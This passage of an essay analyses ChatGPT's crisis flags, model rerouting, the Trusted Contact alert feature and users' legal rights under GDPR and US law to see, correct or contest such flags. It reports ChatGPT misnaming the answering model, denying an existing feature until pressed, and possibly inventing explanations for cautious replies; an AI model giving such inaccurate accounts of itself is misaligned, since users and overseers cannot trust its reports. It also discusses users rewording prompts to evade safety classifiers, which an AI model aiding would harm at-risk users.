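- *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) includes a test of four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, but never the exact model name.
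- *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked models which of ten models had written a given text. Their accuracy was close to the 10% they would have achieved by guessing.

The second result offers ChatGPT users limited reassurance, because GPT-4o, GPT-5 and the safety model belong to the same family. An answer that names only the family can't reveal a switch between them. The model has to get its exact name from the app's instructions, so its answer is only as accurate as those instructions.

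Users who asked ChatGPT which model was answering got conflicting results. Another person in LyraHalewick's thread asked on at least 20 messages, and ChatGPT always named the selected model, even when the label on the web showed a different one. Either the label was wrong, or ChatGPT's instructions named the selected model whichever one was answering. Phoebe2 reported in *All my GPT-5.6 windows reverted to 5.5 Thinking for 3 days* that ChatGPT identified itself as GPT-5.5 Thinking in chats set to GPT-5.6. These anecdotes don't concern crisis flags, but they suggest that asking can sometimes reveal a switch, and that an answer naming the selected model doesn't rule one out.

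The novelist may also ask too late. If the switch lasts only one message, the ordinary model may receive the question, name itself correctly and so mislead the novelist about which model answered the scene. Asking which model wrote the earlier reply doesn't solve this unless the app supplies a record, because models recognise authorship poorly. The novelist would do better to put the question in the same message as the scene.

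Asking the chatbot why a reply was cautious is even riskier, because the chat model may not have access to a separate classifier's result and could produce a plausible explanation unrelated to what happened.

### Labels and exported data

A label naming the model that answered doesn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has shown this label when a user hovers over the Regenerate button, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. But users have to check each reply, and the labels may not always be right. One person in LyraHalewick's thread saw GPT-5.5 on the phone app and GPT-5.4 on the web for the same message. In August 2026, another user complained that the label named GPT-5.6 Sol on replies that seemed to come from a smaller model.

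Exported data are more useful because they provide a written record. Users can export their conversations, according to OpenAI's *Consumer privacy*. LyraHalewick's export had separate fields for the conversation's default model, GPT-5.5 Thinking, and the model ChatGPT had selected for each message, GPT-5.4 Thinking. A novelist checking an old reply could look for the same mismatch.

Even with the export, LyraHalewick had to ask OpenAI whether the cause was a bug, a test or a restriction on the account. Support passed the case to specialists, and the right model came back after about two weeks, with no explanation in the thread. The two fields show that the model changed but not why. They also match if the default model wrote the cautious reply, as it now does in many sensitive ChatGPT conversations. A legal request for personal data might return more information than the export.

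OpenAI's help pages could mislead a user about why they were rerouted. *Troubleshooting model feature access* describes a notice that access to a model is temporarily limited. It lists possible reasons such as heavy demand, usage limits, suspicious activity and a possible breach of the terms, but not a crisis flag. A rerouted novelist who read this page might conclude that OpenAI suspected them of breaking the rules.

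OpenAI notifies individual users about some other automated judgements. Its *Why am I receiving a suspicious activity alert?* explains security warnings and what to do about them, and adds that they don't necessarily indicate wrongdoing. OpenAI says ChatGPT also notifies users of temporary restrictions meant to prevent misuse. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company said it might pause a conversation if the model seemed to have misinterpreted the user's instructions, so that the user could review what had happened. That month it also introduced a Privacy Center covering chat privacy, memory, data use and account security, but the announcement doesn't mention crisis flags or safety summaries.

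### Trusted Contact

OpenAI gives clearer notice through Trusted Contact, the optional feature it launched on 7 May 2026. An adult with a personal account can name one other adult, who has a week to accept. Either of them can end the arrangement later. The process after a flag has four steps:

1. Automated monitoring detects that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger.
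2. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person and suggests how to start the conversation.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the case. OpenAI aims to complete this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers find that there may be a serious safety concern, the contact receives a brief message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app.

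The user therefore learns of the possible consequence and can reasonably infer the cause and its general content, though not necessarily which passage triggered the flag. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* also promises that if the user gets no notice, the conversation won't go to human review and the contact won't be told. For enrolled users, the absence of a notice is therefore informative, though it doesn't rule out a flag that only changes a reply or leads to a safety summary.

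OpenAI deliberately limits what it tells the contact. The message names the user and says they discussed suicide in a way that "may indicate a serious safety concern", but doesn't quote the chat. At launch OpenAI gave the general reason as self-harm, but the help page now refers to suicide. The sample message also warns that the system may have misinterpreted the conversation, which gives the contact a reason to listen if the user says the alert was a mistake.

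Suppose the novelist has named a sister as the person to alert and pastes in the death scene one evening. When the notice appears, the novelist may have less than an hour to call her and explain that she might get an alert about a fictional character. The call could prevent most of the harm, but only if the sister answers and believes the explanation.

The novelist has no comparable way to reach the reviewers. The launch post and the help page don't describe a button for disputing the flag, a message with the reviewers' decision or an appeal after an alert has gone out. OpenAI invites feedback through the help page's chat bubble, which could help it improve the feature, but it doesn't promise there that anyone will reconsider a case. The novelist could type an explanation into the original conversation and hope that a reviewer sees it.

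OpenAI could also do more to prepare trusted contacts for mistaken alerts. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* gives sensible advice on what to do if the user confirms having suicidal thoughts, doesn't want to talk or can't come to the phone. It also warns that an alert may not reflect what someone is experiencing, but it has no advice on what to do if the user says the flagged message was fiction.

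Many users may not know that ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature exists. In September, NPR (2026) reported that its reporter, her editor and several other ChatGPT users had never received a prompt about it, and neither had a producer who created a new account. When the reporter asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, it replied, "Maybe you're thinking of another app", and acknowledged the feature only after she insisted. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that the feature wasn't yet available in voice mode and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts and significant distress. The spokesperson described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

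Suggesting the feature for choosing a contact only when someone seems distressed is a poor way to give notice, because people in less urgent need are better able to set it up. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer it to everyone before an emergency. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple, but said they might have been harder to follow if she had been very upset. In focus groups, people with experience of suicidal thoughts had told her and her colleagues that they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, pointed out that people who feel they are a burden may not want to name anyone.

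To receive this notice, the novelist has to accept the risk that OpenAI will alert another person by mistake. This is awkward for someone worried only about false alarms, because the same monitoring could in principle inform them without contacting anyone else.

### The case for telling the user

The argument for notice runs as follows:

1. A user can't contest a flag without knowing or suspecting that it exists.
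2. The user often has evidence that would show a wrong flag to be wrong.
3. The company often can't get that evidence unless the user provides it.
4. So when a flag costs the user something, the company should tell them about it, unless the notice would do more harm than good.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but it applies only to individual disputes. An auditor can discover that a classifier misreads fiction, and OpenAI can fix it, without any novelist hearing about a flag. Someone might also object that a flag lasting one message leaves nothing to contest, because the model the novelist chose is answering again by the time they have read the notice.

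That is a good objection to a formal notice with a case number, but a weak one to a line under the reply explaining that another model answered for safety reasons. The line would let the novelist ask again with more context, and would help them notice if the same thing happened with every chapter. A brief flag can also lead to a safety summary, and notice is most valuable in that case because the summary's effect appears only in a later chat.

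Most people might see too few notices to find them a nuisance. OpenAI estimates that about one message in 2,000 contains explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that average rate, someone who sends 20 messages a day would see a notice about once every 100 days. People who write about suicide would see far more, and they are also the most likely to need an explanation. A system that raised many false alarms would produce more notices, which would give the company an incentive to reduce false alarms.

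The second premise is strongest when the system has misread the text, because the chat may not include the novelist's earlier chapters or a police report about a stalker. It is weaker when the dispute is about the user's state of mind, because someone who says "I'm fine" may be telling the truth or may be in danger and want to be left alone.

Telling users about a flag could help some of them evade protection. A suicidal user who learns that one wording triggered a flag might try another, or present a request for dangerous information as fiction. Allison (2026), in *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature can alert a trusted contact*, similarly worries that heavy-handed safeguards may push the people most at risk towards workarounds. Allison offers no evidence for this, but the risk is plausible.

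Secrecy only partly prevents users from learning what triggers a flag, because a banner, a refusal or an abrupt change of tone shows them that some wording had an effect. Lex found apparent triggers for the router by comparing prompts, without any notice from OpenAI. The company can also tell a user the cause and general content of a flag without revealing the phrases or threshold behind it. "This chat seems to discuss suicide" gives the novelist enough to respond to, but is little help to someone trying to defeat the classifier.

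OpenAI accepts some of this risk with Trusted Contact, which warns the user before anyone alerts the contact. A person in danger could use that time to ring the contact and pretend that nothing is wrong. If the user may be planning to hurt someone else, a warning could let them hide evidence or act sooner, and the potential victim has had no say in that risk. Delaying or withholding notice is therefore easier to justify in that case than when the user is a novelist whose only documented loss is a worse answer.

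The third premise needs a qualification, because a company can sometimes get the missing evidence by asking a question without announcing a flag. If ChatGPT asks, "Is this scene from a story, or is some of it about you?", the novelist learns roughly what is suspected and can correct it at once. Such a question is easy to ask and could prevent the loss altogether. But it covers only the current conversation. The novelist still wouldn't learn about a safety summary written last week, and a separate classifier might not take the answer into account.

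The most serious objection is that a notice might harm someone who already feels watched. If a person with paranoid beliefs read that an automated system had flagged their conversation, they would have real evidence of monitoring to add to imagined evidence. Someone with suicidal thoughts might feel exposed or ashamed and end the conversation before getting help.

OpenAI tells trusted contacts that, according to research, asking people whether they are suicidal doesn't increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour. This indirectly supports asking a user plainly whether the scene is autobiographical. It doesn't establish how people react when they learn that someone, let alone software, has already assessed them as being at risk. Unlike a line of text, a clinician who explains a risk assessment can see the patient's reaction, answer questions and change the assessment. The finding also concerns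 suicide, so it offers no assurance about people with delusions of surveillance.

However, people can discover a flag on their own, and finding hidden data may frighten them more than a calm explanation would. One of the subscribers Nield quoted in autumn 2025 complained of "secret safety routers". Finding a hidden model name in an export could be worse for someone who fears hidden observers than reading a sentence from the company. Nobody has shown which does more harm, so a company should test different notices with clinicians and people who have experienced psychosis before showing them to everyone.

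The wording of the notice could reduce the risk. A notice that "our system detected possible delusions" makes a claim about the user's mind that the chat alone can't support. A better notice would describe only what the user wrote and how ChatGPT's answers may change: "This conversation mentions being followed. ChatGPT may answer more cautiously because it can't check what happened. You can add anything that would help." This would be accurate whether or not the user is being followed, and it would give someone with a police report a reason to mention it.

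## Legal rights to see, correct and challenge a flag

A user who gets no notice can still ask the company what it has recorded, and in some places the law requires the company to answer. Suppose the novelist lives in Dublin, the nurse who asked about a lethal dose of painkillers lives in Seattle, and ChatGPT has wrongly flagged both. The novelist can rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The United States has no equivalent, and its federal health privacy law mainly covers healthcare providers and insurers, so the nurse's rights depend mostly on state law.

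### Why a flag is data about the user

The GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person, including opinions. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), an Irish trainee accountant wanted to see his marked script from an exam he had failed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both his personal data, because the term covers "opinions and assessments" that relate to someone through their content, purpose or effect.

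A flag such as "this chat mentions suicide" is probably information about the account's owner once the company stores it with the account and uses it to decide how ChatGPT answers them. The company might argue that the flag describes only a text, but its purpose and effect then concern the owner.

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data about health, including mental health. Three other CJEU rulings suggest that a crisis flag qualifies, even a false one:

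- In *OT* (2022), a Lithuanian law required officials to publish declarations that named their partners. The court held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation and so counts as sensitive data.
- In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the court treated orders for non-prescription medicines as health data about the customer, although the customer might be buying for someone else. The nurse's question is similar.
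- In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court held that the protection doesn't depend on whether the revealed information is correct.

This is a problem for the company because Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers a person's vital interests, but only if they are physically or legally unable to consent, and a third requires a law that serves a substantial public interest. Facebook left out the EU when it introduced automated suicide detection in 2017, and press reports linked that choice to privacy law. A court would probably try to interpret Article 9 in a way that allows chatbots to be used to look for users in danger, but the novelist can reasonably ask which exception the company relies on.

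### What an access request could reveal

Under Article 15, the novelist can ask for a copy of their personal data, why the company uses it, who has received it and how long the company will keep it. The company normally has one month to reply and can take two more for a complex request. The right should cover safety summaries, which OpenAI's documentation describes no way to view. The novelist could also learn how long "a limited time" is.

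The request may still produce nothing useful. A summary could expire before the reply is due. If a classifier scored the chapter and the system discarded the score, the company can't hand it over. And if the chat model became cautious by itself, the transcript may be the only record.

OpenAI might want to refuse access because a suicidal user could use the answer to evade detection. The GDPR has no general exception for that, but it protects the rights of other people and lets the EU and its member states restrict access by law for certain important aims. A company could therefore defend withholding a flag about planned violence more easily than one about the novelist, and it could probably keep the exact threshold secret in both cases.

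Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola have shown that these requests can work. Six Uber drivers wanted to know how the company's systems used their data for matching, pricing and ratings. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about some of their automated systems, according to netzpolitik.org's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. But the drivers had to go to court, with their income at stake, and few people would do that over a week of guarded replies from a chatbot.

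A complaint to a data protection authority is free but can be slow. Nowak requested his exam script in May 2010. The Irish authority declined to investigate, citing a rule on frivolous or vexatious complaints, and the CJEU didn't decide the case until December 2017. The same authority would probably lead on a complaint about ChatGPT, because OpenAI serves EU users through an Irish company.

### How an inference can be inaccurate

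Article 16 lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected. The novelist can most easily challenge a plain factual mistake, such as a safety summary that records a character's suicide plan as the novelist's own, because the transcript shows whose plan it was.

A flag that says only "high risk" is harder to correct. The company can reply that the record is accurate because the system did reach that conclusion on that date. *Nowak* gives this reply some support. A candidate can't use the right of correction to change wrong exam answers, as Mondaq's *ECJ examination answers are personal data* explains. The court's examples of inaccuracies were answers attributed to the wrong candidate and comments that didn't record what the examiner thought. By analogy, a flag would be inaccurate if it belonged to another account, but not merely because the classifier had judged badly.

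But the court also tied accuracy to the purpose of the data, and this helps the novelist. An exam is meant to show what a candidate knew on the day, so a corrected answer would make the script useless. A crisis flag is meant to guide how a chatbot treats someone. The argument for correction then runs:

1. The record "the system judged this user to be at risk" can be true when the user is not at risk.
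2. If the company uses the record only to study its classifier's mistakes, the record is accurate for that purpose.
3. If ChatGPT uses the record as a reason to treat the user as at risk, its accuracy for that purpose depends on whether the user is at risk.
4. The company should therefore correct the record, or stop using it in this way, if the user isn't at risk.

The third step is the disputed one. A company could answer that the flag is meant to mark possible danger, so a flag on a safe person is accurate if the danger seemed possible. This argument works for a cautious label based on a correct reading of the text, but it is weaker if the system missed the words "Chapter 12" at the top of the page, or if a later chat relies on a flag that is weeks old.

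Britain's data protection regulator, which applies a law derived from the GDPR, advises that when a diagnosis proves wrong, the patient's record should show both the original diagnosis and the later finding. Deleting the first diagnosis would make the patient's treatment look inexplicable. A mistaken crisis flag could likewise stay on file for auditors, marked as wrong, while ChatGPT ignored it.

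The novelist would still need evidence. The European Law Blog's *Outed, profiled, and unable to prove it* cites *Deldits* (2025) as an important case for trans people. In that case, the CJEU required authorities to correct a refugee's inaccurate gender data. It held that they could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence but could not insist on proof of surgery. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could fairly ask the novelist for an earlier chapter, but demanding a psychiatric assessment would probably go too far. Someone who says "I was never in danger" may have no evidence beyond their own word.

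### Adding a statement, and pausing the flag

Article 16 offers a way around some of this by letting people have incomplete data completed, "including by means of providing a supplementary statement". The novelist could ask the company to attach the sentence "The man who dies is a character in my novel." Nobody then has to decide how the novelist felt that night. The company can keep its judgement, and anyone who reads the record will also see the novelist's statement.

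The remedy works only if ChatGPT receives the statement along with the original summary. Keeping the statement only in a customer support file would change nothing. A person in danger could add a false statement, so the company couldn't let every statement cancel a flag. It could treat the statement as further evidence, much as it would if the user had explained the scene in the chat.

Article 18 is more drastic because it lets the user require the company to store the data but largely stop using them while it checks a claim that they are inaccurate. This might restore normal service to the novelist within days, but it could also switch off a safeguard at the worst time for someone who really is suicidal. The company may still use the data to protect another person's rights or for an important public interest. Protecting the user from themselves isn't a listed exception, though a company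 could argue that preventing suicide is an important public interest.

### The proposed right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study law and ethics at Oxford, argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects people poorly against what companies conclude about them. They proposed a new right for "high-risk" inferences, which are invasive or damaging to a person's reputation, hard to verify and used for important decisions. Before using such an inference, a company would have to explain:

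- why the underlying data are an acceptable basis for it;
- why the inference is relevant to the decision and acceptable for that purpose; and
- whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable.

The person could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable. If the flag was for mania, OpenAI might have to justify treating forty messages sent between midnight and dawn as evidence. It would also have to show how reliable its method was, which could provide the missing figure for how many flags are wrong.

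The legal scholars Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argue in *Opinions can be incorrect (in our opinion)!* (2020) that the GDPR's accuracy rule already applies to opinions, and that it should. If they are right, the novelist can dispute a bad inference now, which weakens the case for a new right. Companies would also object that the required explanations could expose trade secrets, a conflict that Wachter and Mittelstadt themselves discuss.

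The proposal is also weak for someone in the novelist's position, because a method can be acceptable, relevant and reliable and still be wrong about one person. Like an audit, the company's advance explanation would mostly help future users. Only the later challenge would help the novelist, and it would face the same shortage of evidence as a request for correction. A right limited to "important decisions" might also exclude a flag that only makes replies more guarded.

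### Objecting to the use of a flag

Under Article 21, the novelist could object to the use of the flag without proving it wrong, if the company relies on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires no consent. The company must then stop using the flag unless it has compelling grounds that override the novelist's interests. Preventing suicide is a compelling aim, but the company would have to weigh it against the novelist's situation. It is a much weaker reason to keep a safety summary about someone who has shown that they write crime fiction for a living.

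A pending case could help people who object to a record that is accurate only in saying that a past event happened. In Belgium, a former Catholic wanted the Diocese of Ghent to remove him from its register of baptisms, but the diocese only struck through his entry, leaving it legible. According to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the CJEU, concluded in October that a person in his position may seek erasure, though the Church could still show overriding grounds for keeping the entry. Her opinion isn't binding, but she considered the right available even though the baptism undoubtedly took place. A flagged user could similarly argue that they may seek erasure of a flag even though the system did raise it.

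### Whether a guarded answer is a "decision"

Article 22, which seems to offer what a flagged user wants most, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. If the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

The CJEU has interpreted "decision" broadly. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that in *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, keep or end a contract. OpenAI therefore couldn't escape Article 22 just by calling a flag a signal that another part of its system acts on. It is harder to determine whether the flag's effect is significant enough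 for Article 22 to apply.

In their guidance, European regulators judge a decision by whether it significantly affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, has a prolonged or permanent impact, or leads to exclusion or discrimination. One rerouted answer almost certainly fails this test, because the user can ask again a minute later. A safety summary that influences weeks of replies is more likely to meet it, but a novelist who gets worse notes on a death scene still hasn't lost anything comparable to a job or a loan. A carer who can't get safety information about a parent's tablets comes closer to such a loss, though they could ring a pharmacist.

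The sum at stake needn't be large, judging by the case of CK, an Austrian woman. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month. But refusing a contract shuts someone out completely, whereas a guarded ChatGPT still answers.

An alert to a Trusted Contact could easily be significant, but OpenAI's staff review the case first, so the decision isn't solely automated. Article 22 therefore seems not to cover the most serious consequence of a flag, and the automated consequences are too mild to qualify. The novelist could try to extend *SCHUFA* by arguing that the reviewers draw so strongly on the flag that it is the real decision. That would be plausible if they approved nearly every flag after a glance, but the novelist would need OpenAI's records to prove that they did.

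### The right to an explanation

CK's case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, set the standard for explaining automated decisions. The operator had relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company. The company told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the judgment, available from the legal database BAILII, the information she received indicated very good credit, but the assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. An Austrian court asked how much the company had to reveal.

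According to the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation of an automated decision must let the person affected understand and challenge that decision. Under the judgment, a complicated formula isn't enough, but a company could show how different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides what the person may see.

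A good way to explain a crisis flag would be to show what change to the message would have prevented it. For example, OpenAI could rerun the classifier on a novelist's flagged message with "Chapter 12" added at the top. If the flag disappeared, the novelist would know what had gone wrong and how to avoid it next time. This would be more reliable than asking the chatbot for its reasons. However, the right to this explanation is certain only for decisions covered by Article 22, and most crisis flags probably aren't.

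### The Digital Services Act and the AI Act

Two newer EU laws contain promising rights, but they apply poorly to how a chatbot treats its own user. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, services that store users' content must give reasons when they restrict content or accounts. Articles 20 and 21 require online platforms to handle complaints and let users take disputes to an outside body. These duties apply when the provider claims that the user's content is illegal or breaks its terms, which it doesn't do when it flags a user as in crisis. Articles 20 and 21 also apply only to platforms that spread users' content to the public, so they don't cover a private chat.

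But if OpenAI mistook a thriller for a real plan to hurt someone and closed the writer's account for breaking its rules, Article 17 might entitle the writer to reasons for the ban, provided that ChatGPT counts as a service that stores users' content.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems. Spotting distress in typed messages doesn't appear to be on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Emotion recognition is on the list, but the Act defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, so a system that judged distress from a user's voice might qualify even though one that read the same words wouldn't. Even then, the right would apply only if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects. The Act's duties for high-risk systems have also been delayed until December 2027 and August 2028, according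 to Clubic's *On a l’impression que la Commission écoute davantage ceux qui enfreignent*, an interview with the digital rights group EDRi.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The current rules still apply, but the novelist's rights may change soon. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament also has a position, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* for the privacy association IAPP. The Croatian business magazine Lider reported in *Kraj cookie bannera?* that members of Parliament tabled 1,840 amendments and that the lead negotiators hope for a committee vote before February 2027.

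Four of the proposals could affect a flagged user.

The EU Council would keep the current definition of personal data and add a provision on data that carry a code in place of a name, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The privacy group noyb sees this as narrowing the definition, The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports. The change should matter little for a flag that OpenAI stores with a named account, but it could matter if OpenAI passed coded flags to a contractor that couldn't identify the users.

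A company could refuse an access request as excessive if it showed "an abusive intention". The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of repeated, near-identical requests made only to cause harm, so a single request to see and correct a flag should be safe. Researchers for the European Trade Union Institute worry more about the Commission's version, which could let a company refuse people who want evidence for another dispute. A user who planned to sue over a false alert might then have to argue about their motive before seeing any data.

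The Commission wanted to move away from Article 22's general ban on automated decisions, according to *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) by AK Europa, an Austrian labour organisation. An early Council draft dropped the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Parliament's draft report from June also largely kept the safeguards, MLex reported in *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Article 22 may well survive in something like its present form.

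According to The Paypers' account of noyb's analysis, the Council's text would presume that a company using personal data for AI has an overriding legitimate interest. The novelist would keep the right to object, but might start from a weaker position because of this presumption. The presumption might not cover health data, which need their own exception under Article 9.

### The nurse in the United States

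The nurse's rights would depend on the state where the nurse lives. The table covers the case where the company has stored a flag linked to the nurse's account. Its last row describes a bill that isn't law.

| Law | See the flag | Correct it | Delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington: My Health My Data Act | Probably | No | Probably |
| California: Consumer Privacy Act | If the company used it to build a profile | Yes, with evidence | Doubtful |
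| Colorado: Privacy Act | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Colorado: 2026 law on automated decisions | Only after an adverse decision in a listed field | Same | No |
| Federal: People-First Chatbot Act | No, only the chat | No | Yes |

In Washington, the nurse is well placed to find the flag because the state's My Health My Data Act covers inferences about mental health, including those a machine draws from other information. Hanson notes that Connecticut's privacy law also protects inferred health data. Under Washington's Act, the nurse can ask for the data and a list of third parties that received them, and can have the data deleted, but has no right to have them corrected. This hardly matters for a bare flag, since deletion removes the mistake. It matters more for a summary that is mostly right, because the nurse can't change one sentence and keep the rest.

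Washington's law also requires a company to get consent before it collects health data, unless it needs the data for a service the person requested. Yet Washington is one of the states with a chatbot safety law. Hanson describes a general conflict between such laws, which require companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, and privacy laws that restrict the resulting inferences.

If the nurse moved to California, the right to know would cover inferences that a company uses to build a profile of someone's characteristics, including "psychological trends". The state's attorney general confirmed in 2022 that this includes inferences the company generated itself, though the company doesn't have to reveal the algorithm behind them. A safety summary looks like part of a profile, but a flag that affected only one reply may not. The right to delete covers information collected from the consumer,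 so it may not cover inferences.

In California, if a company refuses to correct disputed health data, the consumer can add a written statement of up to 250 words for each item. A user could write, for example, "I am a nurse, and I asked because a patient had taken an overdose." As with the GDPR's supplementary statement, the value of this statement depends on whether the chatbot uses it.

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, passed in 2026, gives people a chance to correct the data and have a person reconsider the outcome when an automated system has materially influenced an adverse decision. The law covers only decisions in education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare and essential government services, as quoted in *Pre-Rulemaking for the Automated Decision-Making Technology (Senate Bill 26-189) and Chatbot Safety* (2026), the Future of Privacy Forum's letter to the state's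 attorney general. It would apply to a hospital that used a chatbot to decide which patients to see, but almost certainly not to a guarded answer from ChatGPT, even if the question was about medicine.

The older Colorado Privacy Act is more useful to the nurse, because its rights to see, correct and delete personal data apply as soon as a company processes the data, even if there has been no adverse decision.

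Colorado's new chatbot safety law may also lead companies to keep more records. It requires them to have a procedure for "repeated or severe crisis indicators", and a company can't tell that an indicator is repeated without some record of the first. FPF asks lawmakers to clarify which data companies may use to detect risk, how long they may keep them and what limits apply after a crisis signal. It also wants guidance to avoid implying that a company can know for certain whether a user is suicidal. Neither request would by itself give users a way to dispute a flag, but a limit on how long companies keep the data would at least stop mistaken flags from staying on record indefinitely.

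### The draft federal chatbot law

The *People-First Chatbot Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would give users nationwide new rights over their chats. Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced it as H.R. 9619 on 9 July (Office of Congresswoman Valerie Foushee, *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce Legislation to Protect Children and Americans’ Privacy*, 2026). It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

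The bill requires companies to give users their chat logs on request. It defines a chat log as the user's input, the chatbot's output and any record of either. A crisis flag is none of these, so the nurse would receive only a transcript, which they could probably export already. The right to deletion is broader because it also covers personal data, which the bill defines to include inferences, so the nurse could require the company to delete a flag that it didn't have to show them. A request to delete everything would cover a flag the nurse hadn't seen, but it would also delete their past chats.

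The bill also restricts the use of labels that a company creates by "profiling" users. Its definition of profiling includes detecting emotional vulnerability, which sounds like it would cover a crisis flag, but excludes processing chat logs for user safety. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), the model bill behind it, contains the same exclusion. The model bill gave users access to chat logs but no right to delete them, and the federal bill adds that stronger right.

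Another clause could restrict safety summaries, perhaps by accident. It would bar a company from using personal data other than the user's own input to shape a chatbot's replies, unless the user had made a request that required it and had consented. A safety summary is the company's inference about the user, not the user's input, so the clause, read literally, would stop ChatGPT from using one without consent. The safety exclusion wouldn't help because it applies only to profiling. If the sponsors don't intend this, they could allow safety summaries on condition that users can see and dispute them.

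### When a false label is no ground for a lawsuit

The nurse may not be able to sue for damages in federal court, even over a clear violation of a US law. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) began when a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car. The credit agency TransUnion had compared only first and last names before marking his credit report as a possible match with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals.

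Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert. TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to businesses, and the Supreme Court let those people claim damages for its failure to take reasonable care over accuracy. The Court rejected the same claim from the other 6,332 by five votes to four, because their false alerts had stayed in TransUnion's files. The majority compared such an alert to an insulting letter left in its writer's desk drawer. A person must have suffered a concrete harm to have standing, which is the right to bring a case in federal court.

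A crisis flag that never leaves OpenAI and changes nothing resembles the 6,332 alerts that stayed in TransUnion's files. A mistaken message to a Trusted Contact is closer to the 1,853 that were sent out, because another person has read something false and damaging about the user. A flag that only changes the chatbot's replies falls between the two. It has had an effect, unlike the alerts that stayed in the files, but a court would still have to accept worse answers as a concrete harm. A subscriber who paid for one model and got another could point to lost money. The nurse, who got a helpline number and had to look up the dose elsewhere, would have a weaker case.

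The ruling doesn't bind state courts, which have their own rules on who can sue. But to sue under Washington's health data law, a person must have suffered an injury to their business or property, so distress at the label isn't enough. The nurse could still complain to the state's attorney general, who can enforce the law without showing that the nurse lost money.

The Supreme Court also observed that the 6,332 hadn't shown that they knew about the alerts. It left open whether someone who knew and suffered emotionally as a result might have a claim. A company may therefore reduce its risk of being sued by not telling a user about a false flag.

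## Whether appeals against age prediction can serve as a model

A company has some legal reason to keep quiet about a false crisis flag, but OpenAI tells users about another automated judgement and lets them overturn it. ChatGPT estimates whether users are under 18 and gives suspected minors a more restricted service. Adults restricted by mistake can prove their age, which is the closest thing in ChatGPT to the appeal the novelist would want.

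### How an adult leaves the teen version

OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025) set out the principle that users whose age is uncertain should be treated as under 18, and that adults should have a way to prove their age. The rollout began in January 2026. Since August, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the system has automatically placed anyone it estimates to be under 18 in the teen version.

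The current procedure, as described in OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, has six steps:

1. The system looks at signals such as the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. It can override the date of birth the user gave when signing up.
2. If a new prediction suggests that someone using the adult version may be a minor, ChatGPT switches on the teen protections. The user gets an email and a prompt in the app, and the account stays active.
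3. The user can check their age category in the account settings, but can't edit their date of birth there.
4. To contest the category, the user goes to Persona, an outside company that verifies identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both.
5. Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days. OpenAI never receives either, only a date of birth or an age estimate.
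6. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the teen protections, and OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

This appeal could help some people who believe they have a crisis flag. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists depictions of self-harm among the content that the teen protections restrict. If ChatGPT took the novelist for a teenager, it might therefore resist working on the death scene without having raised a crisis flag. The novelist could check for this in the settings and correct it by using a passport as proof of age.

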